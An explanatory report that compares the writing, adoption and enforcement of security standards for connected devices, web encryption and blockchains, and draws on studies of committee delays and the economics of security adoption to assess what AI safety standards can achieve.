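# What earlier emerging technology standards predict about AI safety standards

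## What a standard is, and three earlier cases in outline

A technical standard is a written, agreed specification of how to build, test or run a product, a system or an organisation. Standards can specify the thread of a screw, the pressure a water pipe must bear, or how a company reviews its own risks. International committees have been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, when AI was already in use, and some governments now rely on them to make AI safer. Consumer connected devices, blockchains and the early web also had many users before anyone had settled their security rules. How those rules fared is limited evidence about what AI safety standards can achieve.

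Most official documents take their definition of a standard from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. The guide defines a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", with rules or guidelines for common and repeated use (quoted in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). A standards body is an organisation that writes standards by a set procedure. Consensus and approval distinguish a standard from norms and de facto standards, which are often called standards too. A norm is a practice that people in a field expect of one another, whether or not a standards body has written it down. A de facto standard is a specification that became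 common through use, without a formal body's approval.

Standards can specify performance or design. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a performance standard for a water pipe gives the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and the maker may use any material that passes. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out a steel pipe that would withstand the same pressure. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards because they leave room for invention, but how well such a standard works depends on the quality of its test.

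Another difference, more important for safety, is who is harmed when a maker ignores a standard. Many standards exist to make products work together, and the benefit of adopting one grows as others adopt it, which is called a network effect. A maker who ignores a compatibility standard suffers immediately because the product won't connect, but one who ignores a security standard may not suffer at all, since the harm often falls on someone else. For example, the owner of a hijacked camera can still watch the picture while the camera is used to attack a stranger's website.

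### Three routes to a standard

The most official way to set a standard is through a formal committee. At ISO and IEC, national delegations have equal votes, and the two organizations' joint committee on AI, SC 42, is the most established body in the field according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). ETSI, CEN and CENELEC do comparable work in Europe. Accredited bodies typically require a super-majority and a formal response to every good-faith objection before they approve a text, so a published standard has wide agreement behind it. The process also takes time, and ISO and IEC usually revise a standard only every five years. They fund themselves partly by selling their standards, most of which are behind a paywall.

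The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open engineering group that maintains many of the internet's protocols, works differently. Anyone interested can take part, and people attend as individuals, not as delegates of a company or country. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) gives its working principle as "rough consensus and running code", meaning that the group relies on its members' engineering judgement and on experience with software that already implements the specification. A draft revision of the IETF's process rules keeps the requirement that a full Internet Standard have several independent implementations that work with one another.

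A standard can also arise when others adopt one party's design. Rival designs may compete until the market settles on one, or a party that is powerful enough may impose its own. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives the example of AT&T, which long set the rules for connecting equipment to the US telephone network. This route can be quick because nobody has to wait for agreement. But the quality of the result depends heavily on who is in charge, and Farrell and Simcoe point out that such a party is not always benevolent or able to identify the best technology.

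A standard often takes more than one of these routes. A company's design can become a de facto standard and later go to a committee, as happened with encryption on the web.

### What makes anyone follow a standard

Publishing a standard doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. Alvestrand writes that the IETF neither mandates nor polices the use of its standards, and asks only that those who claim to follow one do so as written. Farrell and Simcoe find the same of standards bodies in general, which mostly rely on persuasion and network effects. Any further force a standard has comes from elsewhere, and this can happen in four ways.

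Voluntary choice is the weakest. A company follows a standard because it finds the text useful, or because customers think better of it for doing so. Britain relied for years on voluntary codes to improve software security (Martin 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

A contract binds more firmly, because a buyer can make meeting the standard a condition of purchase. Government purchasing rules work this way, and *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) lists them among the main ways nominally voluntary standards spread.

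A gatekeeper is a party that can keep a product from being used or sold, such as a browser maker, a retailer or a regulator. A private gatekeeper can do this without legislation. Apple, for example, controls which applications run on its iPhone, and a developer who rejects Apple's conditions cannot reach iPhone users. A private gatekeeper's commercial interests can also influence the conditions it sets.

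*What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) describes several ways that law can use a standard. A government may write its own. The US federal standard for child car seats, for example, runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies even the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. A government may instead make a standards body's document binding by referring to it in law. Or it may treat following the standard as sufficient but not necessary, so that a company can comply with the law by other means if it can prove that it has. The European Union's harmonised standards work in this last way. They are European standards that the European Commission has requested, and following one counts as evidence of meeting the related EU law.

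World trade law uses the word "standard" only for voluntary texts and calls compulsory ones technical regulations. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that under Guide 2 a standard may be voluntary or compulsory.

### Claiming to follow a standard and passing a test

Conformity assessment means checking that something meets a standard. The maker can check its own product and issue a declaration, or an independent body can check it and issue a certificate. Carnahan and Phelps consider a maker's declaration suitable where a failure would do little damage, or where penalties exist and somebody can take bad products off the market. The International Accreditation Forum, a former association of the bodies that vet certifiers, rejected the idea of "self-certification" in *Self-certification is not a real thing*, though it accepted that a company may honestly declare its own compliance.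 Nobody can be "certified by ISO" either, because ISO writes standards and leaves certification to outside firms.

A certificate can also cover less than a buyer supposes. A management-system certificate, such as one for the security standard ISO 27001, attests that an organisation has and follows certain policies and procedures, not that a particular product is secure. Even a product certificate covers only what its standard covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, certifying a coffee pot to a standard that covers only the cord does not show that its heating element is safe.

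Conformance is whether a product that claims to follow a standard does so when tested.

### Connected devices, the web and blockchains

Consumer connected devices, or the Internet of Things (IoT), are household goods with an internet connection, such as cameras, door locks, baby monitors, televisions and toys. Makers sold many of them with the same factory password on every unit and no plan for fixing flaws. ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security* describes how attackers used these devices to spy on owners, mine cryptocurrency and flood websites with traffic. To flood websites, they used botnets, which are large sets of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker. The best-known botnet is Mirai. The main standard developed in response is ETSI's EN 303 645. Its 2020 version has 33 requirements and 35 recommendations, and a maker who skips a recommendation must record why. A separate document sets out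 the tests, which the maker may run in-house or have a laboratory run.

The United Kingdom turned a small part of this into law. Under the UK government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), a manufacturer has three duties:

- No universal default passwords. Each unit must have its own password, or the user must set one. Passwords that merely count upwards ("password1", "password2") do not qualify, and neither do passwords that an attacker could work out from public information.
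- A way to report flaws. The manufacturer must publish a point of contact for security problems and say when a person who reports one will receive an acknowledgement and further news. Such a public statement is a vulnerability disclosure policy.
- A stated period of security updates. The manufacturer must publish the minimum period, with an end date, for which it will supply updates. It may lengthen the period later but not shorten it.

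These duties are modest. They set no minimum update period, so a manufacturer that clearly announces one month of updates complies, and they do not require anyone to fix a reported flaw. A manufacturer can meet them by following the matching provisions of EN 303 645 or by holding a current label from the Japanese or Singaporean security scheme.

The web's problem was keeping traffic private. The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) is the set of rules by which a browser requests a page and a server returns it. It sends everything as readable text, so anyone on the path between the two, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, can read a password or alter the page. HTTPS sends the same messages over an encrypted connection. The browser company Netscape designed the original encryption protocol, and the IETF later took it over and renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS).

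Encryption is of little use if the server is an impostor, so browsers use certificates to check a website's identity. A certificate is a file that ties a website's name to a public key, one half of a matched pair of cryptographic keys. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the website's identity, signs it. When a browser connects, the server presents its certificate, and the browser checks that the name matches, that the certificate has not expired, and that the signature traces back to an authority the browser trusts. The server then proves that it holds the secret half of the key pair, and the two sides agree on a fresh key for encrypting the session. If a check fails, the browser warns the user or refuses to connect. These checks don't establish that the site's owner is honest, since a fraudster can get a valid certificate for their own domain. The rules at issue are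 TLS itself, the requirements that browser makers place on certificate authorities, and the norm that every site should use HTTPS.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Some blockchains, especially Ethereum, also store programs called smart contracts, which run as written and often hold money. A token is a unit of value whose ownership is recorded by a smart contract, and it may represent a currency, a share in a project or a collectible item. Anyone can call a public contract, so if its code contains a mistake, an attacker can use it to withdraw other people's money without altering the program. Usually no bank can reverse the payment, and developers often cannot change the code after release. Interface standards such as ERC-20, which began as a proposal by Ethereum developers, fix the names and behaviour of a token's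 basic functions so that any wallet or exchange can handle it. These standards cover compatibility, so a token can follow ERC-20 exactly and still contain a ruinous flaw. Security has relied more on norms, chiefly the reuse of well-tested code and an outside review before launch.

### Four measures

Time to publication is the interval from the first public demonstration of a danger to the publication of a formal standard that addresses it. Alvestrand observes that a document that arrives a year after the core decisions is often far less useful than one available when people are deciding. But NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) warns that a standard written ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even incoherent.

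Uptake is the share of a standard's intended followers who claim or appear to follow it. Researchers can sometimes observe it from outside, for example by scanning websites for HTTPS, but sometimes they have to rely on what companies say. Uptake can be high even when conformance is poor, so product tests matter as well as surveys.

Enforcement concerns who can refuse, fine or exclude those who do not comply, and how often they use these powers. A record of cases is stronger evidence of enforcement than a power that nobody has used.

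Effect on real incidents, meaning whether the standard made attacks, thefts or injuries rarer or less severe, is the hardest of the four to establish. A fall in incidents after publication is not enough evidence, because attackers also change their targets and other defences improve.

### What counts as an AI safety standard

Several kinds of text are now called standards or do similar work. Management-system standards specify how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and review its own performance, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main example for AI. CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised European standards, at the Commission's request, to support the EU's AI Act. Codes of practice are sets of commitments that companies may sign. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models gives signatories a way to show that they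 meet the Act's obligations before harmonised standards are available.

The remaining kind is the safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. A safety framework is not a standard under Guide 2, because a single company writes it and no recognised body approves it. It is closer to one company's design, which others may copy. If several developers adopt similar policies, the result is a norm, which could perhaps become a de facto standard in time.

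## How long the earlier standards took to write

For connected devices, the web and blockchains, this section counts the later dates from when a danger became public. A first text followed, then a formal standard in two of the cases, and much later a binding rule.

The dates for connected devices are the clearest. The Mirai botnet spread by trying about sixty common factory usernames and passwords, and in September and October 2016 its operators used it to knock large websites offline. The UK government published a draft code of practice in March 2018 and the final code, with 13 guidelines, that October. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The UK law took about as long again, coming into force on 29 April 2024, three years and ten months after the standard. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act,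 which covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a network, entered into force in December 2024, but as adopted most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027, more than eleven years after Mirai.

The dates of the web's security standards are further apart. In April 1989 Steven Bellovin, then a researcher at AT&T, published a paper on security flaws in TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries nearly all internet traffic. For example, the protocols had no way to verify the source address on a packet of data, so an attacker could pose as a trusted machine and run commands on someone else's (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026). A few months before Bellovin's paper, a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, had disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those online. Netscape published its encryption protocol, the Secure Sockets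 Layer (SSL), in 1995. The IETF published its successor, TLS, in January 1999 and HTTPS in May 2000, as Requests for Comments (RFCs) 2246 and 2818. No law made websites in general encrypt, but the payment card industry required it for card transactions, and the US government told federal agencies to support HTTPS on all their websites by the end of 2016.

The formal standards process has hardly addressed the security risks of blockchains. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a coding mistake in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. ISO approved a blockchain committee, TC 307, that September, with security in its remit, according to Standards Australia's *Australia to Lead International Blockchain Standards Committee* (2016). The committee first met in April 2017 and published its vocabulary, ISO's *Blockchain and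 distributed ledger technologies* (2020), three years and three months later. A reference architecture, a general description of the parts of a blockchain system and how they fit together, followed in February 2022 as ISO's *Blockchain and distributed ledger technologies* (2022). The clause on security fills about one of its 52 pages.

Ethereum's developers worked much faster than ISO on compatibility. They posted the ERC-20 token interface in November 2015, ten months before ISO had a committee, and finalized it in 2017, about three years before ISO had a vocabulary. Neither that interface nor the reference architecture does much to prevent theft. A three-part standard on smart contract security would, by covering secure development, code review and a method of diagnosis, but ISO still listed all three parts as working drafts in June 2026.

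| Case | Danger becomes public | First public text | Formal standard | Binding rule | Danger to standard | Danger to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | Mirai, September 2016 | UK code of practice, October 2018 (draft in March) | EN 303 645, June 2020 | UK law, April 2024 | 3 years 9 months | 7 years 7 months |
| Web encryption | Bellovin's paper, April 1989 | SSL, 1995 | TLS, January 1999 | US federal websites only, end of 2016 | 9 years 9 months | 27 years 8 months |
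| Smart contract security | The DAO theft, June 2016 | None from ISO | None from ISO by June 2026 | No general rule | More than 10 years | None yet |

### Other starting dates

These intervals depend heavily on the second column, which someone else could fill in differently. For example, public evidence that factory passwords were dangerous predates Mirai. In March 2013 an anonymous researcher announced that they had taken over about 420,000 devices, many of them home routers, by logging in with default passwords or none, and had used them to map the internet. Counting from then, EN 303 645 took more than seven years. If ETSI's earlier technical specification counts as the formal standard instead, the interval from Mirai shrinks to two years and five months.

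Bellovin's 1989 paper is arguably too early a starting point for the web, which did not exist then, and TLS addresses only some of the flaws listed in the paper. The IETF published the unencrypted HTTP/1.0 in 1996 and HTTPS four years later. Counting from 1996, the web took about as long as connected devices, so the table doesn't show that standards bodies became quicker between the 1990s and the 2010s.

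Smart contract security still ranks last. Even counting from the committee's first meeting instead of the theft, ISO has gone nine years without a standard on it. The choice of starting date also does not affect the gap between a standard and a binding rule, which was nearly four years for connected devices and more than sixteen for the web.

ETSI and the IETF both had the advantage of starting from a finished text that someone else had written. ETSI started from the British code, and the IETF started from SSL 3.0, which it changed only modestly to produce TLS 1.0. ISO's experts on smart contracts apparently had no single text of similar standing to adopt.

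### Where a committee draft loses time

An ISO standard passes through up to six stages. The first is a three-month vote on the proposal. Under ISO's rules, a simple majority of the committee's participating members must agree, and at least five must actively support the work and nominate experts. In the second stage, a working group prepares a draft, and it can circulate further drafts until its experts are satisfied (Standards Norway, 2024). The parent committee may then review the text or send it straight to the enquiry stage, where all national members vote and comment for twelve weeks. The last two stages are an eight-week final vote and publication. ISO held the final vote on its blockchain vocabulary from 13 April to 8 June 2020 and published the standard five weeks later.

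The three votes take about eight months in total. The rest of a project's several years is spent drafting and resolving the comments from each round. In June 2026, for example, the blockchain committee's list showed that two of the three parts on smart contract security had reached their third working draft but were still at the second stage.

Harmonised European standards go through an extra stage before drafting and another after it. CEN and CENELEC cannot begin until the Commission has adopted a formal request, and a finished standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* gives the 2024 averages as 1.7 years for the request, 3.1 years for drafting a standard that began in Europe or 4.4 for one based on an ISO or IEC text, and 1.2 years for publication and citation. The Commission's average for the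 whole process was 6.1 years.

Drafting alone takes longer when a standard will support a law. Standards that the Commission had not requested took 2.6 years to draft if they began in Europe and 2.7 if they came from ISO or IEC. Requested standards took about half a year longer if they were European and nearly two years longer if they were international. CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference to the Commission's checks, especially reviews by the consultants who compare each draft with the law. They had a reason to blame the checks, because they were answering a complaint aired in the European Parliament that standards take eight years. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system, as summarised in Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025), also lists recurring quality problems in the drafts, which matter more now that EU court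 rulings have led to stricter checks. Both explanations are probably right, since a long delay requires both a weak draft and a strict check.

### Commercial conflict at the IETF

Some of the time spent drafting a standard goes to disagreement about who will profit from it. The best measurement of this comes from the economist Timothy Simcoe, who studied the IETF as the internet became a business. To become an IETF standard, a draft needs a working group chair to judge that there is rough consensus, a call for comments within the group, another to the whole IETF, and finally a steering group's approval. According to *HTTP Cookies*, an account of one contested IETF standard, a working group's tasks usually take 12 to 18 months.

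*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) begins with a model of a committee in which each member sponsors a design. Designs improve over time, so some waiting benefits everyone. But a member whose design loses may have to rebuild a product or pay royalties to the winner, which gives it a reason to hold out. The winner can try to get agreement by offering a technical compromise or a cheap licence. The committee waits longer than is good for its members only when both losing is costly and concessions cannot fully make up for the loss.

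To test this, Simcoe collected the drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that went through at least one revision. For drafts that became standards, the time from first submission to last revision averaged 774 days, a little over two years. As a proxy for commercial interest, Simcoe used the share of email addresses on a group's mailing list that came from companies, which the paper calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Among IETF participants as a whole, this share rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

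Comparing commercial groups directly with academic ones would be misleading if the commercial groups also had harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore also compared a second kind of IETF document. Informational and experimental RFCs go through the same review as standards, often in the same working groups, but they carry no endorsement, so a company gains little by blocking one. Any delay that affects both kinds equally must come from something other than a fight over the outcome. Simcoe's estimate of the delay caused by conflict is the delay that commercial interest adds to standards beyond any it adds to the other documents.

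In Simcoe's main estimate, each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation grew by 30 points, which adds up to nearly eight months. Comparing documents within the same working group gives 5.4 days a point, and correcting for drafts that switch from one track to the other gives 12.3, so a fair range for the total is five months to a year. The effect was largest near the applications that people use, where firms were competing to introduce new products, and close to zero in the older layers of the network.

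Conflict explains only part of the slowdown. Each year, standards took 49 days longer than the year before, and uncontested documents took 31 days longer. Most of the growing delay must have come from things that affected both, such as crowded review queues or more complicated technology. The comparison is imperfect, because authors sometimes moved a standard that met fierce resistance onto the track for uncontested documents.

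These examples all concern standards that decide whose technology everyone else must use. The British rules on passwords and flaw reports favour no particular company's design, which may be one reason ETSI finished quickly. Security rules that require an expensive architecture, or one that a single firm already owns, could lead to the same kind of fight.

### How OSI lost to TCP/IP

The Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) design for computer networks is the most famous case of a committee producing a standard too late. ISO started work on it in 1977. In 1984 it published the basic model, which divides a network's tasks into seven layers. Detailed protocols for each layer were to follow. The international body for telephone and telegraph standards also worked on OSI, and the European Community, the national telephone monopolies, IBM and the computer maker DEC supported it.

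TCP/IP was already running by 1984. Its specifications date from September 1981, and ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, switched entirely to it on 1 January 1983. Bucknall and colleagues contrast how TCP/IP and OSI were developed. The engineers behind TCP/IP followed what became the IETF's principle of running code, and revised the text as they learned from using the protocols. ISO's national delegations aimed to write complete OSI specifications before anyone implemented them. They also had to reconcile many competing interests, and did so partly by adding more to the specifications. The resulting texts were so complex that makers had trouble building OSI products that worked together, which was the purpose of the standards.

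By the early 1990s many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email sent over TCP/IP. From 1993 the rapid growth of the web made TCP/IP impossible to displace. Governments had tried to help OSI by requiring it in their purchases, as the United States did from 1990, but dropped those requirements within a few years. A few pieces of OSI survived, including X.509, the format of website certificates.

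TCP/IP had other advantages over OSI besides speed. American defence money paid for it, universities already used it, and network effects worked in its favour. A late compatibility standard has to overcome those network effects, so OSI is a poor guide to what happens when a security standard is late. EN 303 645 had no rival standard of comparable standing to displace, but it did have to contend with devices already sold and makers used to doing nothing about security. OSI's lesson about trying a rule out before completing it does apply to security standards. ISO had delegations of experts and a long schedule, but neither showed it that its texts were too hard to implement.

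### The 2026 plan for faster European standards

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that it estimates would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and companies could use interim documents to help show that they comply while the full standard is being prepared. Drafters could make more use of specifications from outside the official European bodies, and other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. If standards still failed to arrive, the Commission could adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications".

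A two-year cut would be hard to achieve, judging by the 2024 averages. The Commission's request and its final citation together took 2.6 years. If those stages stayed the same, drafting would have to fit into about a year and a half to reach a four-year total, but CEN and CENELEC need 2.6 years even for ordinary standards with no law attached. The Commission would therefore have to shorten its own stages, or the drafters would have to start much more often from an existing text. The Commission has begun to shorten its stages, and CEN and CENELEC report that citation now takes 0.7 years, down from 0.9. The provision for outside specifications would help drafters start from existing texts.

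The proposal would also require standards bodies to give small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities more say. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other associations and published on 3 December, welcomes the aims and asks for still stronger representation. Broader participation may well improve the standards, but Simcoe concluded from the IETF's experience that a wish for speed may be incompatible with open participation and consensus. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to examine the proposal.

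### Whether speed costs quality

In theory, slow committees can produce better standards. When two sides each refuse to give way, the side with the better design will tend to hold out longer if it has more to gain from winning, so the delay helps to select the better design. But *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) finds that such a contest can be far too slow, and *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe) shows that choosing a design at random straight away sometimes does better. A neutral party with the power to break a deadlock can improve on both methods.

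In Simcoe's data, the IETF standards that took longest to write received more citations from later documents, while the uncontested documents showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that argument improves a standard, but as Simcoe acknowledges, it fits equally well with the idea that important standards attract both more argument and more citations.

The cases offer little support for the defence. OSI was slow to write and hard to use. The blockchain vocabulary took more than three years to write, yet ISO's *Blockchain and distributed ledger technologies* (2024) replaced it after three and a half years, and another revision is under way. In the European system, poor drafts cause delays, so better drafting would save time.

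Writing a standard quickly can leave serious flaws in it, though. Netscape's SSL 2.0 let an attacker force a connection onto the weakest encryption that both sides supported, and Netscape had to replace it within two years. The IETF banned SSL 2.0 in 2011 and SSL 3.0 in 2015. In 2021 it also retired TLS 1.0, its own more deliberate version. Both the quick design and the careful one eventually needed replacing, and browsers and servers had to be able to drop the old versions.

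The fallback in the Commission's proposal carries a different risk. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's national trade board, raises the questions of who would write these texts and whether the process would be as open as the one for harmonised standards. The Commission could write a specification quickly on its own, but it would miss some of the objections a committee would collect, including those from engineers who know that a requirement can't be implemented.

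## Why firms and users adopt security measures: models and experiments

Even when a standard arrives on time, firms and users have to spend money or effort to follow it, and they may gain little in return. Economists give three main reasons why many don't adopt security measures. The benefit may be small until others adopt them too, the harm from a weak product may fall on strangers, and buyers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another. Experiments with labels, warnings, notices and quarantine help show which problem matters in which setting.

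### Waiting for others to go first

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model a security technology with network effects. Each user has a fixed cost of adopting, such as the price of a certificate and the time to install it. Each also gets a benefit that depends on who else has adopted and never falls when someone new joins. Waiting carries no penalty, so a user adopts only once the benefit exceeds the cost.

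User *i* adopts a technology if the benefit *b<sub>i</sub>(A)*, where *A* is the set of adopters, exceeds the cost *c<sub>i</sub>*. The technology can spread without help only if users can join in an order where each gains on joining. If nobody gains from going first, no such order exists, and the technology stays unused even if everyone would be better off using it together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem. The tipping point is the level of adoption at which the benefit overtakes the cost, and beyond it adoption continues by itself.

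In their graphs, each user's benefit is ln(1 + *Qx*), where *x* is the share of users who have adopted and *Q* is a constant that determines the benefit at full adoption. Each new adopter adds slightly less benefit than the one before. A straight line makes the arithmetic easier without changing the logic.

Suppose ten firms are deciding whether to adopt a protocol for encrypting their messages to one another. A firm that adopts gains £2,000 from using it internally, plus £4,000 for every other firm that has adopted. The table gives each firm's cost of adopting and the benefit it would get if the firms adopted in order of cost, from lowest to highest. All the figures are invented.

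| Firm | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (£000) | 3 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 37 | 50 |
| Benefit on joining (£000) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 38 |

Firm A would spend £3,000 to gain £2,000, so it waits. Every other firm would also gain only £2,000 by going first, at a higher cost, so no firm adopts. But if A and B had already adopted, C would spend £9,000 to gain £10,000, so it would join, and D to H would follow one after another. The tipping point is therefore two firms. Firms I and J would stay out because their costs would exceed their gains.

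With eight adopters, each gains £30,000, a total of £240,000 against a combined cost of £112,000. The group misses out on the £128,000 net gain because A and B would each lose £1,000 by adopting early.

A subsidy of £2,000 each to A and B is enough to start the chain. The remaining six firms that join need no payment.

A free tool lowers every firm's cost of adoption. If it halves the cost, A's falls to £1,500, which is less than its gain of £2,000, so A adopts and the other nine firms eventually follow. If it cuts the cost by only a quarter, A would still pay £2,250, and no firm adopts. A small difference in how much the tool saves can therefore decide whether all ten firms adopt or none do.

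A penalty makes staying out more expensive. With a £2,000 fine, A to H join, while I and J pay the fine. With a £13,000 fine, all ten join. J spends £50,000 to gain £38,000, but its joining is worth £36,000 to the other nine, so the group gains overall. Ozment and Schechter point out that whoever imposes such a rule must either cover the losers' costs or expect them to resist. A firm also considers how likely it is to have to pay the fine. If a regulator catches one offender in ten, a £20,000 fine deters a firm about as much as a £2,000 fine it is sure to pay.

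| Intervention | Firms that adopt | Benefits minus adoption costs (£000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| £2,000 subsidy to A and to B | A to H | 128 |
| Free tool that cuts costs by a quarter | None | 0 |
| Free tool that halves costs | All ten | 280.5 |
| £2,000 fine | A to H | 128 |
| £13,000 fine | All ten | 181 |

The last column leaves out the subsidy, the fines and the cost of building the tool. Agreement among firms can also work without outside help. If A, B and C adopt together, each gains £10,000.

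Ozment and Schechter found several of these mechanisms in real protocols. Secure Shell (SSH), which lets people run commands on a remote computer, replaced older tools that sent passwords as readable text. An organisation got almost the full benefit as soon as it switched its own machines, and its administrators could order the switch. The new commands worked much like the old ones, so switching took little effort.

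IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, spread among companies as a way to connect staff to the office network. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, cite IPsec and SSH as protocols that overcame the bootstrapping problem. Ozment and Schechter are probably right to be more cautious. One company's private network gives outsiders no reason to adopt IPsec, so it did well inside companies without spreading to general traffic.

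A mandate on part of a population can fall short of the tipping point for wider adoption. Card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, and merchants and banks complied, but the rest of the web did not follow. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates in all, at prices from $20 to almost $1,000, while .com alone had 40 million registered names.

Protocols that prove who sent a message face an extra obstacle to adoption. Suppose Bob's email program checks signatures, and an unsigned message arrives in Alice's name. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob doesn't know whether she has. He can accept unsigned mail, which gives up most of the protection, or reject it and lose contact with everyone who hasn't adopted. Losing those contacts makes adopting less attractive, so more people must adopt before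 the tipping point is reached.

Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would solve this. DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into network addresses, and a domain could use it to announce securely that it signs everything it sends. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues put DNSSEC's own adoption in single digits, partly because of collective action problems.

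Because the case studies don't measure each user's costs and benefits, the threshold model can explain nearly any low adoption rate as adoption stuck below its tipping point. The model also assumes that the people who pay for security are the ones who benefit from it.

### Harm that falls on strangers

Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines on the internet with air pollution and traffic congestion, because the people who connect them don't bear the full consequences. They repeat the economist Hal Varian's observation that a consumer might well pay $20 to stop a virus from destroying their own hard disk, but might not pay it to stop a virus from using their computer to attack a company's website.

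Who bears the loss from a security failure can matter more than how much anyone spends on security. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to British bank staff growing careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

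The ten firms behave quite differently when most of the benefit goes to strangers. Suppose they now make cameras, and the security measure is a separate password for each unit, which mainly protects websites that a botnet would otherwise attack. Their costs are the same as before, but each firm gains only £500 from adopting, however many others do so. There is no tipping point, because one firm's adoption doesn't make the measure more attractive to the next. The £2,000 subsidies to A and B persuade no firm to adopt, and neither does the tool that halves costs. The £13,000 fine that brought in all ten firms now brings in only four, and it would take a fine of about £50,000 to bring in J.

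Temporary pressure may therefore be enough to get a compatibility standard adopted, but a security standard that mainly protects third parties probably needs constant pressure, or a cost so low that firms hardly notice it.

How much one firm's effort matters may also depend on how everyone's efforts combine. Anderson and Moore use the example of a medieval city. In a siege, the city is only as safe as the stretch of wall guarded by its laziest family. If two champions settle the dispute by single combat, only the best knight matters, and in a war of attrition the total effort counts. In Varian's model of the last case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs makes the effort and the others free-ride. Botnets are probably closest to this case, since each additional device gives an attacker more power and one careful manufacturer removes only its own share.

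### Quality that buyers cannot see

Buyers might still reward secure products if they could recognise them. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained what happens when they can't, using the example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't. A buyer might offer the average value, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons remain, and the price falls to about $1,000.

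Anderson and Moore argue that the software market has the same problem as Akerlof's used-car market. Buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's security claims, so they won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. The problem is worse in software because often even the vendor does not know how secure the product is.

The value of certification depends on who applies for it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman derived this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and tested it on about half a million of the most visited websites.

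Edelman measured trustworthiness with automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and look for spyware.

Of 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Untrustworthy sites were thus more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal, so it failed the test. Edelman found the same pattern after controlling for a site's popularity and type, and when looking only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

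The pattern also fits a slow decline in the quality of certified sites. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman could only judge the early members by how the same sites behaved years later. A certifier that starts with reputable members earns a good reputation, which gives less reputable sites a reason to buy its certificate. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and earned its fees from the sites it certified. It reported revoking two certificates in ten years, and concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

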